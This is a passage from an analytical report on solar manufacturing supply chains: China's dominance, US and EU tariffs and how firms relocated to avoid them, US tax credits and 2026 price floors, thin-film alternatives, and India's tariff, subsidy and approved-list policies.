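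The first local subsidy in the study's database dates from 2007, the year China became the largest producer, although the city of Wuxi had invested in Suntech six years earlier. The results are therefore better evidence about how the industry grew and improved than about how it began.

There is a strong case that foreign demand and know-how started China's rise in solar manufacturing. Martin Green, a solar researcher at the University of New South Wales, argues in *Revisiting the history books* (2016) that Australian expertise, American investment and German policy mattered more than support from the Chinese state. Suntech's listing on the New York Stock Exchange in 2005 fits his account. Its share price more than doubled within months, and other Chinese solar firms soon listed their shares too. But Ball, in *China’s Solar-Panel Boom and Bust*, notes that Suntech then expanded largely with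 money borrowed from governments and banks. Foreign demand also doesn't explain why China gained more from it than Germany, whose manufacturers sold to the same customers.

China came to dominate solar manufacturing partly because of how its companies set up and ran their factories. Companies that handled several stages of production put the plants close together, which cut transport costs and let engineers share what they learned. One executive told Gallagher and Zhang that his firm had bought much the same equipment as its foreign rivals but used it to cut thinner wafers. Locally made machines also helped. In an interview with pv magazine (2023) about Suntech's early years, a company insider recalled that cheap Chinese ingot pullers made single-crystal wafers cheaper than lower-grade wafers from Germany. Still, solar equipment was among the last things China learned to make for itself.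 European, American and Japanese firms dominated the equipment market as late as 2012, when a government plan called for 80 per cent of the equipment to come from Chinese makers by 2015.

The OECD doubts that scale and learning account for the whole fall in prices, because Chinese factories stood partly idle for much of the period and many earned no profit. It attributes some of the fall to a glut sustained by subsidies. Judging by the OECD's own figures, overcapacity could explain much of the fall after 2019 but is a poor explanation for the fall before then. In 2019 module makers used more than 80 per cent of their capacity, and the price had already fallen to 0.28 dollars per watt, 93 per cent below its 2005 level.

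The size of today's subsidies is also in dispute. *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* (Zhu and Guo, 2026) examines more than 5,300 listed Chinese companies and argues that the newer industries now rely mainly on their own earnings and money from shareholders. That may be true across those industries, but solar companies have earned little lately.

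### Overcapacity and losses

The first bust lasted from 2011 to 2013. European governments had cut their subsidies and Chinese plants were running at about half capacity, but local governments kept backing loans to build more. Suntech defaulted in 2012 and went bankrupt in 2013. Foreign firms suffered at least as much, and Germany's QCells and SolarWorld both became insolvent during the 2010s. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that cheap silicon panels also undermined promising alternative technologies.

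The second bust was larger. Companies built factories rapidly after 2020, and by 2024 the average module price was below the break-even point of several Chinese producers. The OECD recorded falling revenue, sizeable losses and job cuts across the Chinese industry that year. Prices rose 9 per cent in 2025, but only to 0.09 dollars per watt. Manufacturers shipped about 706 GW of modules in 2025, while the world's factories could have made wafers for more than 1,230 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*.

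In mid-2025 Beijing began a campaign against "involution", its term for ruinous competition. Caixin Global (2025) reported that ministries held meetings aimed at managing price competition and closing outdated plants. Demand may not help the industry recover this time. PV Tech cites a forecast by the trade body SolarPower Europe that Chinese installations would fall by 24 per cent in 2026.

### What another country would have to reproduce

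Local ownership is one condition for expanding from assembly into earlier stages of production. The companies that moved into wafers and polysilicon were mostly Chinese firms run by people who knew the technology, and they kept the extra profit from each stage they added. A foreign company has less reason to add earlier stages where it has an assembly plant because it already carries them out at home, as with the Hungarian battery factories.

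The country would also need a supplier willing to sell it the machines. Western equipment makers sold to Chinese customers with few restrictions. Most makers of solar equipment are now Chinese, and Beijing has moved to limit exports of some solar know-how.

Chinese banks and local governments kept lending to solar manufacturers through the first bust, and they spread the money over many competing firms, so the industry survived the failure of its most famous company. A government trying to repeat this would have to finance its industry through years of losses. Backing one national champion for four or five years is a quite different approach.

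In their 2026 summary, Banares-Sanchez and colleagues warn that the Chinese result may not apply to every industry, because solar was young and offered more room for learning than a mature industry such as shipbuilding.

Market conditions are probably the hardest to recreate. Chinese firms entered when Europe was paying high prices for panels, and when polysilicon was so scarce that a new producer could earn a 50 per cent margin. Anyone building a wafer or polysilicon plant today has to compete with Chinese factories that have spare capacity and have been selling at a loss. Without a shortage, a government would have to guarantee new producers buyers at prices well above what Chinese suppliers charge.

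## Did tariffs make the United States less dependent on Chinese solar?

In October 2011 SolarWorld, a German-owned company and then the largest panel maker in the United States, asked the government for protection against Chinese imports. American officials have been adding duties ever since. The duties drove a good deal of cell and panel production out of China, most of it to Southeast Asia, but for more than a decade they did little to bring it to America. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Cells, Whether or Not Assembled Into Modules* (2025), American factories made no crystalline silicon cells in 2022 or 2023.

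### Which stage made a panel Chinese

A panel's wafer, cell and final assembly can come from three different countries, so customs officers need a rule for deciding where the panel is from. Manufacturers could escape the duty by moving whichever stage the rule named to another country.

The 2012 duties covered cells made in China, whether they arrived separately or inside a panel. Houde and Wang (2024), in *The Incidence of the U.S.-China Solar Trade War*, list anti-dumping rates from 18 to 250 per cent, plus countervailing duties of about 15 per cent. Panels assembled in China from Taiwanese cells were exempt from these duties. Companies in China therefore bought cells in Taiwan or, SolarWorld alleged, sent their own wafers there to be made into cells and brought them back for assembly. Using customs records, Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare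 Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs*, found that the 2012 duties raised less than 10 million dollars in their first two fiscal years.

In 2014 officials closed the Taiwanese route. The new duties covered panels from any country if the cells came from China or Taiwan, and also panels assembled in China, wherever their cells came from. To avoid the duties, a Chinese company now had to make both the cells and the panels elsewhere, and many chose Southeast Asia. With the Taiwanese route closed, the 2012 duties brought in 566 million dollars in fiscal 2016, according to customs records, but only 54 million the next year as production moved.

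The safeguard tariff of February 2018 was much broader, covering cells and panels from nearly every major exporter. It started at 30 per cent and fell by five percentage points a year. Later in 2018, President Trump added a tariff of up to 25 per cent on many Chinese goods, including solar products. Moving production to another Asian country no longer helped companies much, but assembling panels in the United States did, because the first 2.5 GW of imported cells each year were exempt from the safeguard tariff. Foreign companies opened American assembly plants and panel output rose, but cell and wafer output did not. In June 2019, officials also exempted panels that collect light on both sides. President Biden revoked that exemption in June 2024.

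The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, an import restriction in force since June 2022, applies to earlier stages of production than any of these duties. Customs officers presume that a product with any content from Xinjiang, in China, involved forced labour, and they keep it out unless the importer can prove otherwise. Xinjiang makes a large share of the world's polysilicon, so officers can stop a panel because of its polysilicon, which is made four stages before assembly. A manufacturer can comply by using Xinjiang polysilicon for other customers and buying polysilicon for the panels it sells in the United States elsewhere, including in other Chinese provinces, so a panel that meets the law can still contain a Chinese wafer.

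In August 2023 the Commerce Department found that some producers in Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam were getting round the 2012 duties by using Chinese parts. The finding covered panels that contained a Chinese wafer and more than two of six other materials from China, such as glass, aluminium frames and silver paste. Companies could avoid the duties by slicing their wafers outside China, or by keeping the Chinese wafer and buying at least four of the six materials elsewhere. They had time to make these changes because President Biden had suspended any resulting duties from June 2022 to June 2024.

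American manufacturers then brought ordinary anti-dumping and anti-subsidy cases against the same four countries, and won final duties in June 2025. By then the trade was already shifting again, to India, Indonesia and Laos. Together these three were the smallest source of cells and panels for the American market by value in 2022 and the second largest a year later. In September 2026 the Commerce Department set duties on them as well, with a combined rate of 249 per cent for India and up to 268 per cent for Indonesia (Ojha, 2026, *US finalises solar AD/CVD duties on India, Indonesia, Laos*). *Solar imports from India, Indonesia, Laos injured US manufacturers* (DiGangi, 2026) reported in October that the trade commission had found injury to American producers, which cleared the way for formal duty orders. A panel's origin again depends on where its cells were made, so a panel assembled in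 India from another country's cells falls outside the duties on India.

American producers have already asked for a trade case against cells from Ethiopia. PV Tech estimates that sub-Saharan Africa has 11 GW of cell capacity and describes the companies there as small, mostly private and quick to set up in a new country. By March 2026, more than 92 per cent of the world's module capacity was subject to some restriction on sales to the United States, and in August the government added a tariff on polysilicon.

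### Where the factories went

Cheap land or wages might have drawn Chinese firms abroad even without tariffs. Gerarden and colleagues tried to separate the effect of tariffs from these other causes, using quarterly data on how much each manufacturer produced in each country from 2010 to 2020. Chinese manufacturers produced 5 per cent of their output abroad in 2012 and 20 per cent by 2019.

Some Chinese firms had obtained their own duty rate from the Commerce Department, which was worthwhile only if they sold to the United States. Others had not, mostly because their customers were elsewhere. Both groups faced the same Chinese wages, electricity prices and policies, and before 2012 they developed similarly. Afterwards, the firms with their own rates became more likely than the others to have a plant abroad and produced more there, especially once the 2014 duties took effect.

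Firms that export to America also tend to be larger, and larger firms might have expanded abroad anyway. When the researchers compared only firms of similar size, the effect on foreign output shrank somewhat but remained. They also checked whether companies were merely relabelling Chinese panels in third countries. The data fitted better with companies actually moving the last two stages of production, cells and panels.

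Panel prices in the United States rose by roughly 10 per cent relative to nine other regional markets after the 2014 duties, and by roughly 20 per cent after 2018. The researchers acknowledge that the statistical confidence is hard to judge because only one market had the tariffs.

### What the duties cost

To estimate what would have happened without tariffs, the same researchers built a model of the American panel market from 2014 to 2020. They left out the 2012 duties because firms had avoided them so easily. In the model, a 1 per cent rise in price reduces the quantity of panels that Americans buy by about 1.44 per cent. Each manufacturer chooses how much to sell, knowing that a larger quantity lowers the price. This gives a relationship between a firm's cost $c_f$, the market price $p$ and the firm's market share $s_f$:

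$$c_f = p\left(1 - \frac{s_f}{1.44}\right).$$

A firm with 14 per cent of the market therefore has costs about 10 per cent below the price. Manufacturers don't publish these costs, so the researchers use the equation to infer them from prices and market shares.

A firm with plants in several countries also has to decide where each shipment comes from. If making a panel in country $l$ costs $c_l$ and the duty rate on that country is $t_l$, the country's share of the firm's American shipments is

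$$\frac{[c_l(1+t_l)]^{-\theta}}{\sum_k [c_k(1+t_k)]^{-\theta}},$$

where the sum runs over all the countries where the firm has plants, and $\theta$ measures how readily it switches between them. The researchers take a value of 7.5 from earlier work. They estimate that a panel cost about two-thirds as much to make in China as in the United States, and about three-quarters as much in other producing countries. On these figures, a company with plants in China and Southeast Asia would send about 71 per cent of its American shipments from China if there were no duties. A 30 per cent duty on China alone would reduce that to about 25 per cent.

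The model predicted that the 2012 and 2014 orders would raise $1.40 billion between 2014 and 2020. Customs collected $1.43 billion, which is a useful check on the model because the researchers had not used that figure to fit it.

They compared outcomes with and without the tariffs twice, once with the foreign plants that firms actually opened and once as if the plants opened after the 2014 duties had been in each firm's home country. The table gives the changes in billions of dollars over the whole period. The net effect excludes Chinese profits.

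| | Firms could relocate | Firms could not relocate |
|---|---|---|
| American panel buyers | −6.9 | −8.3 |
| American manufacturers' profits | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Chinese manufacturers' profits | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| US tariff revenue | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| US spending saved on solar tax credits | +10.1 | +12.2 |
| Local air pollution in the US | −27.8 | −34.6 |
| Net effect on the United States | −18.8 | −23.8 |

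The net loss is much more certain than its size, which depends heavily on the value of clean air. Without counting pollution, the United States comes out 9 billion dollars ahead, but only because Americans installed fewer panels and so claimed fewer tax credits, which are meant in large part to make the air cleaner. Gerarden and colleagues therefore also compared outcomes with neither solar subsidies nor pollution. The country still lost 2.7 billion dollars, because buyers lost 5.5 billion while American manufacturers gained 0.8 billion and the Treasury 2 billion. They treat their pollution figures as upper bounds, partly because state rules would have pushed some utilities to build other renewables instead.

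American production rose, but in the model it stayed below a quarter of American demand even after 2018. The tariffs added about 106,000 years of factory work and removed about 434,000 years of installation work. These rough estimates come from multiplying output by the average number of jobs it supports, and they don't count any work installers found in other industries.

### Who paid

Houde and Wang studied only home solar systems, using records of individual installations from 2012 to 2018. Their model has an extra step, in which manufacturers sell to installers, who then sell to households, and both add a margin. They estimate that households would have installed 24.7 per cent more capacity without the duties on Chinese firms.

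The study's sample covers about a fifth of American home solar. In that sample, the duties cost households 413 million dollars, installers 342 million and Chinese manufacturers 356 million. American manufacturers gained only 9 million, and the Treasury collected 508 million. Americans as a whole were about 240 million dollars worse off, before counting the extra carbon emissions.

Houde and Wang found that each dollar of duty raised the final price of a system with Chinese panels by 1.16 dollars, because installers with few local competitors could add a margin to the duty. Gerarden and colleagues estimated that a 1 per cent rise in the average tariff raised panel prices by 0.44 per cent under the 2014 duties and 0.67 per cent after 2018. The two results need not conflict, because Gerarden and colleagues measured the wholesale price of all panels, including those from firms that had escaped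 the duty, while Houde and Wang measured what households paid for systems that bore it in full. When Houde and Wang halved the duties to imitate avoidance, total losses roughly halved, but each dollar of duty still raised the final price by 1.16 dollars.

### Europe's minimum price

The European Union tried a different method in 2013. Under an agreement with the European Commission, Chinese exporters could sell without duties if they charged at least a minimum price, initially 0.56 euros per watt, and stayed within an annual volume limit. Exporters outside the agreement paid duties averaging about 48 per cent. A minimum price lets the foreign exporter keep the extra money that buyers pay, which under a duty goes to the importing government. Some exporters got around these measures too, and in 2016 the EU extended its duties to panels and cells shipped through Taiwan and Malaysia. SolarWorld,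 which had campaigned for protection in both Europe and America, became insolvent in 2017 while the measures were still in force. The Commission let them lapse in September 2018, which gave installers cheaper panels and left Europe buying most of them from China.

### The case for the tariffs

Defenders of the tariffs reply that the duties had many loopholes. Tim Brightbill, the lawyer for the manufacturers behind the latest case, promised to go on "holding bad actors accountable wherever they move next", according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department finalizes steep duties on solar imports* (2026). He also argues that the newest duties close a route that many Chinese-owned companies had used, as DiGangi reports. The right-hand column of the table partly tests this argument. Tariffs that firms could not avoid would have hurt Chinese manufacturers more and helped American ones a little, but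 they would have cost American buyers even more. The test is incomplete because it moves the foreign plants back to China and does not allow firms to build extra ones in the United States, as a supporter of tariffs without loopholes would expect them to do.

The tariffs may also have come too late. China already led the industry before the first duties, and neither study can show what a tariff would have achieved five years earlier. Gerarden and colleagues cite research on American steel rails, a young industry in which protection helped domestic producers become competitive worldwide. Gerarden and colleagues also tested whether a country's manufacturers make panels more cheaply as its industry grows, and found no reliable effect. But the test compares only China and a group of other countries with the United States, whose industry hardly grew, and the model leaves out the gains a firm makes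 from its own experience. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found that Chinese cities did learn from each other's innovations.

Another reply is that a tariff needs to be paired with a subsidy. Gerarden and colleagues simulated replacing the tariffs with a subsidy of seven cents per watt for American-made panels. The subsidy increased work in both factories and installation, and the United States roughly broke even. A subsidy that cost the government the same but covered panels from any country benefited the United States more, because it paid for more solar power. They did not simulate a subsidy and a tariff together, although the United States has had both since the 2022 tax credits.

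The calculations include prices, profits, revenue and pollution, but their most serious omission is the value of being able to keep building solar farms if China stopped exporting. On the estimate without subsidies or pollution, the tariffs cost the United States about 0.4 billion dollars a year. That could be a reasonable price if the tariffs protected the country against a Chinese export stop, which the IEA estimates would cost module factories elsewhere about 1 billion dollars of output a month. But between 2014 and 2020 the country mostly got assembly plants that relied on imported cells.

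### What happened to dependence

Neither study measures dependence directly. Houde and Wang had no data on the polysilicon, wafers and cells inside American-made panels. Gerarden and colleagues knew where each firm had plants and how much it shipped to the United States, but not which plant each shipment came from. Their data also end in September 2020, before the forced-labour law and the trade cases over solar imports from Southeast Asia.

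The N-1 test depends on the weakest stage, so a company that moves its cell and panel plants from China to Vietnam but keeps buying Chinese wafers adds capacity at two stages without changing the result. Luo, Kang and Di (2025), in *Global Supply Chain Reallocation and Shift under Triple Crises*, found a similar pattern across all industries between 2016 and 2023, as American imports shifted towards Southeast Asian countries that rely heavily on Chinese suppliers. Moving solar plants still had some value, as it probably helps to explain why factories outside China could now meet a much larger share of demand for modules and cells than for wafers.

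American thin-film panels, which need no wafers, are exempt from the duties. First Solar, which makes them, belongs to the group that brought the latest case against imported silicon panels. Some of the American manufacturers' gains probably went to First Solar, and any sales it won from imported silicon panels reduced reliance on Chinese wafers.

The evidence since 2024 is more favourable to the tariffs. Two companies, Suniva and ES Foundry, began making cells in the United States in late 2024 and early 2025. The U.S. International Trade Commission found that American producers gained market share in 2024 and early 2025. It attributed the gain partly to the Southeast Asian duties and the end of President Biden's suspension, though the producers had also cut their prices. The tax credits were paying for new factories at the same time, so it is not yet clear how much of the improvement came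 from the tariffs.

Duties on other countries can also make a Chinese cut-off worse. India's main cell exporters are Indian companies, and the United States would want to buy from them if China stopped selling, even though many Indian cells are made from Chinese wafers. In mid-2026, according to PV Tech, the United States could assemble over 66 GW of silicon modules a year but make only about 11 GW of cells. Foreign plants not subject to American duties or to the ownership limits attached to the tax credits could make just under 35 GW more. Even if the United States bought all of those cells, it would lack cells for about 20 GW of its assembly capacity.

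## Did subsidies bring the earlier stages of solar manufacturing home?

For more than a decade, American tariffs pushed solar factories from one Asian country to another. Subsidies did far more to bring them to the United States, at least for modules, the last stage of production. American module capacity has grown by more than 700 per cent since Congress passed new manufacturing tax credits in 2022, according to the *Solar & Storage Supply Chain Dashboard* from the Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA), the sector's main trade body. But most of the cells in American-made silicon modules, and more than 90 per cent of the wafers, still come from abroad.

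### What the American credit pays for

The main subsidy is the 2022 law's per-unit tax credit, called 45X after its section of the tax code. A company that carries out several stages can claim it for each one. *US Section 232 solar import hurdles*, by the polysilicon analyst Bernreuter, lists the rates as 3 dollars per kilogram of solar polysilicon, 12 dollars per square metre of wafer, 4 cents per watt of cell and 7 cents per watt of module. For TOPCon, a common type of high-efficiency cell, the polysilicon credit works out at 0.6 cents per watt and the wafer credit at 4.7 cents, so a panel made entirely in the United States would earn 16.3 cents per watt. A plant that makes 1 GW of modules a year earns 70 million dollars in annual credits, even if it imports every cell.

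The table compares the credit at three stages with the extra cost of the American product, in cents per watt. The extra cost for modules is the difference between American and Southeast Asian prices in Shanghai Metals Market's *US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon* (2026). The extra costs for the other two stages come from Bernreuter.

| Stage | 45X credit | Extra cost of the American product | Share the credit covers |
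|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | 7 | about 4 | all of it |
| Cells | 4 | 17 to 19 | less than a quarter |
| Wafers | 4.7 | about 9 | about half |

A module assembler could match import prices and still keep part of its credit, but a cell or wafer maker could not. The figures are rough and date from 2026, after most of the module plants had opened. Duties on imported panels narrow the module gap. The cell gap is based on selling prices, which probably overstate the cost of making American cells because the cells are so scarce.

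Companies built cell plants before wafer plants, even though the table shows that the credit covers more of the wafer gap, probably because solar developers pay extra for American cells. According to Bernreuter, modules with American cells sold for about 47 cents per watt in mid-2026, against 30 cents for American modules with imported cells. One source of this demand is a bonus on the investment tax credit for solar farms that use enough American components. It is hard to see a similar premium for wafers. Some modules with American cells and imported wafers sold for as much as 70 cents, more than the 65 cents Bernreuter estimates for modules with American cells and wafers.

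A wafer maker also needs cell makers to sell to. American factories made no silicon cells in 2022 or 2023, so anyone planning a wafer plant then would have had to find customers abroad, where Chinese wafers were much cheaper. Polysilicon producers, in turn, need wafer makers to sell to. Corning, the only American wafer maker that PV Tech considered viable, was not producing enough to give new polysilicon plants a reliable market. One industry figure told PV Tech that swings in the chip industry had already hurt polysilicon producers, and that the government might have to ban all solar imports to persuade one of them to build a plant.

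Chinese companies had moved into the earlier stages of solar manufacturing during a shortage, but American companies were considering the same move when new Chinese overcapacity was pushing prices below the cost of production.

### Limits on Chinese-linked companies

Chinese companies could at first claim the credit for plants they built in the United States. In 2025 Congress barred companies with close enough ties to China, which American law calls "foreign entities of concern". It also limited how much a project may buy from them. Officials measure this with the material assistance cost ratio. If a project's components cost $C$ in total and $C_f$ of that went to barred suppliers, then

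$$\text{ratio} = \frac{C - C_f}{C}.$$

PV Tech reports that developers must source at least 50 per cent of components, by cost, from outside China. A rule based on cost is weakest where an input is cheap but essential. Bernreuter puts the cost of an imported wafer at about 3.5 cents per watt. In a panel whose components cost 25 cents per watt, a Chinese wafer would use up only 14 of the 50 percentage points the rule allows for Chinese components, so a developer could meet the rule and still have no panel if China stopped selling wafers.

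The rules on ownership may do more to reduce dependence, because Chinese firms own most of the wafer capacity outside China. Shortly before the rules took effect, Korea's OCI Holdings bought a majority of a Vietnamese wafer plant, according to PV Tech's *Section 232 polysilicon tariffs could be clarified by ‘end of the month’*. A plant under Korean control is less likely to stop supplying American customers on Beijing's orders, even if its capacity has not grown. Ramadan expects developers to struggle for several more years to prove where their cells and wafers came from.

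### American capacity in 2026

In October 2025 SEIA announced that the entire solar supply chain, from polysilicon to module assembly, was back in the United States (pv magazine USA, 2025). This was true in the sense that at least one plant was working at each stage. Solarbe Global gives SEIA's March 2026 count as 66.6 GW of modules, 3.2 GW of cells, 5 GW of wafers and 25 GW of polysilicon. By August, modules had reached 74.1 GW, cells 10.6 GW and wafers 10.3 GW, according to SEIA figures quoted by Bernreuter. The August module figure includes about 16.5 GW of thin-film panels.

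Ramadan's figure for cell capacity matches, but the figure for wafers is only 5 GW. Depending on which count is right, American plants could supply wafers for about 8 to 18 per cent of the country's silicon module assembly capacity.

American imports changed as one would expect if the country had taken over only the last stage of manufacturing. Between 2024 and 2025, imports of silicon modules fell from 54.3 to 33.0 GW, while imports of cells rose from 13.9 to 21.8 GW, according to Shanghai Metals Market. Total imports of cells, whether loose or already in modules, fell by only about a fifth.

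Ramadan expects more than 40 GW of new cell capacity within 18 months. PV Tech's *US solar cell vs module nameplate capacity imbalance* forecasts 96 GW of module capacity and just over 50 GW of cell capacity in 2027. If the cell plants open on schedule, the largest shortage will move back one stage, to wafers. PV Tech's *Wafers lag in 2027 US solar supply chain forecast* projects that American factories will be making more than 30 GW of cells by 2027 but only a little over 10 GW of wafers, so about two-thirds of the cells would need imported wafers.

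Only two companies, Corning and Qcells, had wafer plants working or planned for 2026. Qcells, which belongs to a Korean group, started with modules and is moving into earlier stages, much as Chinese firms did. Corning is moving forward from polysilicon, which its affiliate Hemlock makes in Michigan.

In early 2025, Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2025* (2025) found plans for 14 GW of wafer capacity, of which only a third was under construction. It estimated that even if companies built all of it, American plants could supply only 7 to 23 per cent of the wafers needed each year for US solar installations by 2035. That estimate assumed that the tax credits for building solar farms would continue, but Congress has since decided to end them in December 2027. With fewer new solar farms, the same plants would meet a larger share of demand, but companies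 would have less reason to build them.

### The price floors of December 2026

On 6 August 2026 President Trump imposed new rules on imports of polysilicon and its derivatives under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. The rules, set out in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026), took effect on 4 December. They set a minimum price for imports at each of four manufacturing stages and a 15 per cent duty on ingots, wafers, cells and modules. Raw polysilicon has a minimum price but is exempt from the duty, although several news outlets reported otherwise.

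The table compares the minimum prices with average world prices. The world prices for polysilicon, cells and modules come from the Center on Global Energy Policy's *New US Tariffs on Solar Products Establish Price Floors* (2026), and the wafer figures are based on Bernreuter's figures.

| Product | World price | US minimum price | 15% duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | $5.27 per kg | $21 per kg | no |
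| Wafers | about 3.5 cents per watt | $100 per kg, or about 12 cents per watt | yes |
| Cells | 5.8 cents per watt | 22 cents per watt | yes |
| Modules | 7 to 25 cents per watt (Europe) | 38 cents per watt | yes |

Customs officers enforce the minimum through an extra duty. Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026) gives the example of a module invoiced at 25 cents per watt. If the importer can document that its first sale to an independent American buyer will be at 38 cents or more, it pays the 13-cent difference. Otherwise it pays the full 38 cents on top of the invoice price. The 15 per cent duty applies either way, so the total is about 42 cents per watt with the documents and 67 cents without them.

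The new duties apply to imports from everywhere, unlike the duties on particular countries, as Ramadan pointed out in *US introduces 15% tariffs and minimum prices for polysilicon imports* (Casey, 2026). They are also the first solar duties on wafers from all countries. The safeguard tariff, which expired in February 2026, covered only cells and modules.

For American cell makers that import their wafers, the minimum price for wafers partly cancels out the benefit of the minimum price for cells. With the 15 per cent duty, the price of an imported cell rises from about 9 cents per watt to about 25, so an American cell maker can charge about 16 cents more and still match it. But if the company imports its wafers, they cost it about 10 cents more per watt, so it gains only about 6 cents.

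An American wafer maker gains more. Bernreuter estimates such a company's costs at 12 to 13 cents per watt, while an imported wafer will cost at least 13.8 cents with the duty. The American company also collects a 4.7-cent tax credit, so on these figures a wafer plant could make money.

Many analysts nevertheless doubt that companies will build the plants. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy argues that without new investment the measure will mainly raise costs for solar operators. *Polysilicon and the Merits of Trade Measures as Industrial Policy* (Cai, 2026), a CSIS analysis, concludes that trade measures are unlikely to rebuild American capacity unless the government adds domestic incentives and countries outside China coordinate their markets. In the trade press, *Section 232 may offer ‘limited prospects’ for US solar wafer capacity* (Norman, 2026) describes the effect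 on the earlier stages as disputed.

Investors have several reasons to hesitate. The minimum price for wafers applies only to those imported on their own. A wafer inside an imported cell faces only the minimum price for cells. The protected market for wafers is therefore only as large as American cell production, which Ramadan puts at 5.2 GW. The commerce secretary can also change the minimum prices at any time, which is a risk for a wafer plant that has to earn money for many years. Demand for panels may shrink as they become more expensive. Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas cut their forecast for large American solar farms through 2030 because of the measure, according to S&P Global's *Trump unveils solar trade actions to boost US supply chain; industry split* (2026).

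The proclamation also tries to reward construction. A company that promises to build, refurbish or expand an American plant for polysilicon, ingots, wafers or cells, and to start work by 20 January 2029, can apply to import machines and some products free of the new duties while it builds. Module plants do not qualify, so this is a clearer attempt than 45X to move production into the earlier stages. But a company building a cell plant could use the exemption to import foreign wafers, which would take sales from the wafer makers the measure is supposed to protect.

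Tariffs on imported polysilicon don't help a producer that has almost no American wafer makers to sell to. Since Washington announced the tariffs, the German company Wacker has lost its last two American polysilicon customers and is considering the future of its plant in Tennessee, which employs about 600 people (Stan 2026, *Wacker weighs closing Tennessee polysilicon plant after Trump tariffs, Reuters reports*).

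Higher prices may also distract from the problem of scale. A 2024 study by Germany's Fraunhofer institute for solar energy, the engineering firm RCT Solutions and America's National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimated that a fully American TOPCon module could leave the factory at 30.4 cents per watt, or 14.1 cents after tax credits. Bernreuter, who cites the study, puts the present market price of such a module at 65 cents. The study assumed plants of 10 GW at every stage, while American cell and module factories typically have a capacity of 1 to 3 GW. If the study is right, a few very large factories would reduce the need for protection far more than a higher minimum price would. But it also assumed a profit margin of only 5 per cent at each stage, which is low for investors who remember the previous busts.

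### Thin film as a way round silicon

Thin-film panels use no polysilicon, so the August measure does not apply to them. First Solar, which makes them from cadmium telluride, already accounts for most of the cells made in the United States. About 14 GW of the 19 GW that Ramadan counts are thin film, and the company is opening another plant in South Carolina. BNP Paribas called First Solar the biggest winner from the new rules. Analysts at Jefferies expected a smaller effect and thought the company's panel prices were unlikely to rise above 40 cents per watt.

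A country that wants panels without Chinese wafers can therefore use thin-film technology, which already works at scale, but it would exchange one set of dependences for another. First Solar makes nearly all of America's thin-film panels, so if a product fault or a strike interrupted its supply, there would be no domestic substitute. Its panels also need tellurium, a rare element that refiners obtain mostly as a by-product of copper, so supply responds slowly to higher prices. China refines more tellurium than any other country, and in February 2025 it began to require licences for exports of some tellurium products.

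Depending on tellurium is still less dangerous than depending on wafers. Each panel contains only a thin layer of it, so a manufacturer can hold a large stock at modest cost, and copper refiners outside China could recover more. How much more they can supply could limit the expansion of thin-film production.

### India's approach

India started from an even weaker position than the United States. In the early 2010s about 90 per cent of the panels in its solar projects came from China (Garg and Saxena, 2025, *Mixing Tariffs and Subsidies for Industrial Policy Objectives in Oligopolistic Markets*). The capacity of its large solar farms grew from a few hundred megawatts in 2010 to more than 35 GW by the end of 2020, and domestic manufacturers did not keep up. Seven of the ten largest suppliers were Chinese and two were Indian.

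The government imposed a 25 per cent duty on cells and modules from China and Malaysia in 2018, and the broader customs duty in 2022. In November 2020 it also introduced a production-linked incentive, which pays manufacturers according to how much they make and sell. It set aside about 3 billion dollars for solar modules, with a target of 65 GW of capacity.

Garg and Saxena ask which combination of tariff and subsidy reaches a given production target at the lowest cost to the country. In their model each company chooses its output $q$ to maximise

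$$(1-\tau)\,P(Q)\,q - (1-s)\,c\,q ,$$

where $P(Q)$ is the price of a panel when the whole market sells $Q$ and $c$ is the company's cost per panel. The tariff takes a fraction $\tau$ of the revenue of foreign companies, and the subsidy pays a fraction $s$ of the costs of Indian ones. The government wants Indian output to rise by a fixed amount, and adds up Indian profits, the benefit to buyers and tariff revenue, minus the cost of the subsidy.

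In this model a subsidy alone is never the best choice. If the government adds a small tariff and cuts the subsidy just enough to keep Indian output the same, it collects revenue and spends less. Buyers pay more, but foreign companies with a large share of the market absorb part of the tariff by lowering their prices. Customs records show that suppliers to India did cut their prices when duties rose. A tariff alone works best for small increases in domestic production. For larger increases, the tariff would have to be so high that it shut out nearly all imports and raised little revenue, so a mixture is better. The turning point, estimated from data on Indian solar projects, is an increase of about 8 per cent.

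The largest target simulated was a 15 per cent increase, far smaller than what India was attempting. The model also leaves out what companies learn by producing and how foreign governments might respond. More importantly for dependence, it treats a panel as a single product, so a factory that assembles Chinese cells counts as domestic production just as one that starts from polysilicon does.

India addresses this problem directly with approved lists. The renewable energy ministry lists the manufacturers whose modules developers may use in government-backed projects, and it has since extended the system to cells and then to wafers. A list can be a stronger barrier than a tariff, because a supplier that is not on it cannot get around it by lowering its price. Moving the requirement back one stage at a time should also give each new plant customers, which American wafer makers have lacked. The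 ministry issued the twelfth revision of the cell list in October 2026, PV Tech reported.

The rules may take effect before Indian companies can make enough cells or wafers. Module plants that depend on the protected market would then have to wait for them. In July 2026 Reuters reported on idle factories in India and the country's continuing reliance on China. Indian companies still import wafers for many of their cells, and new wafer plants need polysilicon and machines.

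### The machines

A government can pay for a wafer plant, but the company building it will probably have to buy its ingot pullers and wire saws from Chinese firms. The US government recognised this problem and exempted solar factory equipment from its tariffs on Chinese goods, and the August proclamation allows further relief for companies with approved building plans. American policy therefore encouraged companies to import Chinese machines instead of Chinese panels.

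Tesla was one of them. In March 2026 it was in talks to buy about $2.9 billion of solar equipment from Chinese companies, and it later announced a $10.1 billion solar plant in Texas. A month after the talks became public, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were talking to manufacturers about possible curbs on such sales, which could threaten Tesla's plans, according to The Express Tribune's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026). In May journalists reported that Beijing had blocked one equipment supplier.

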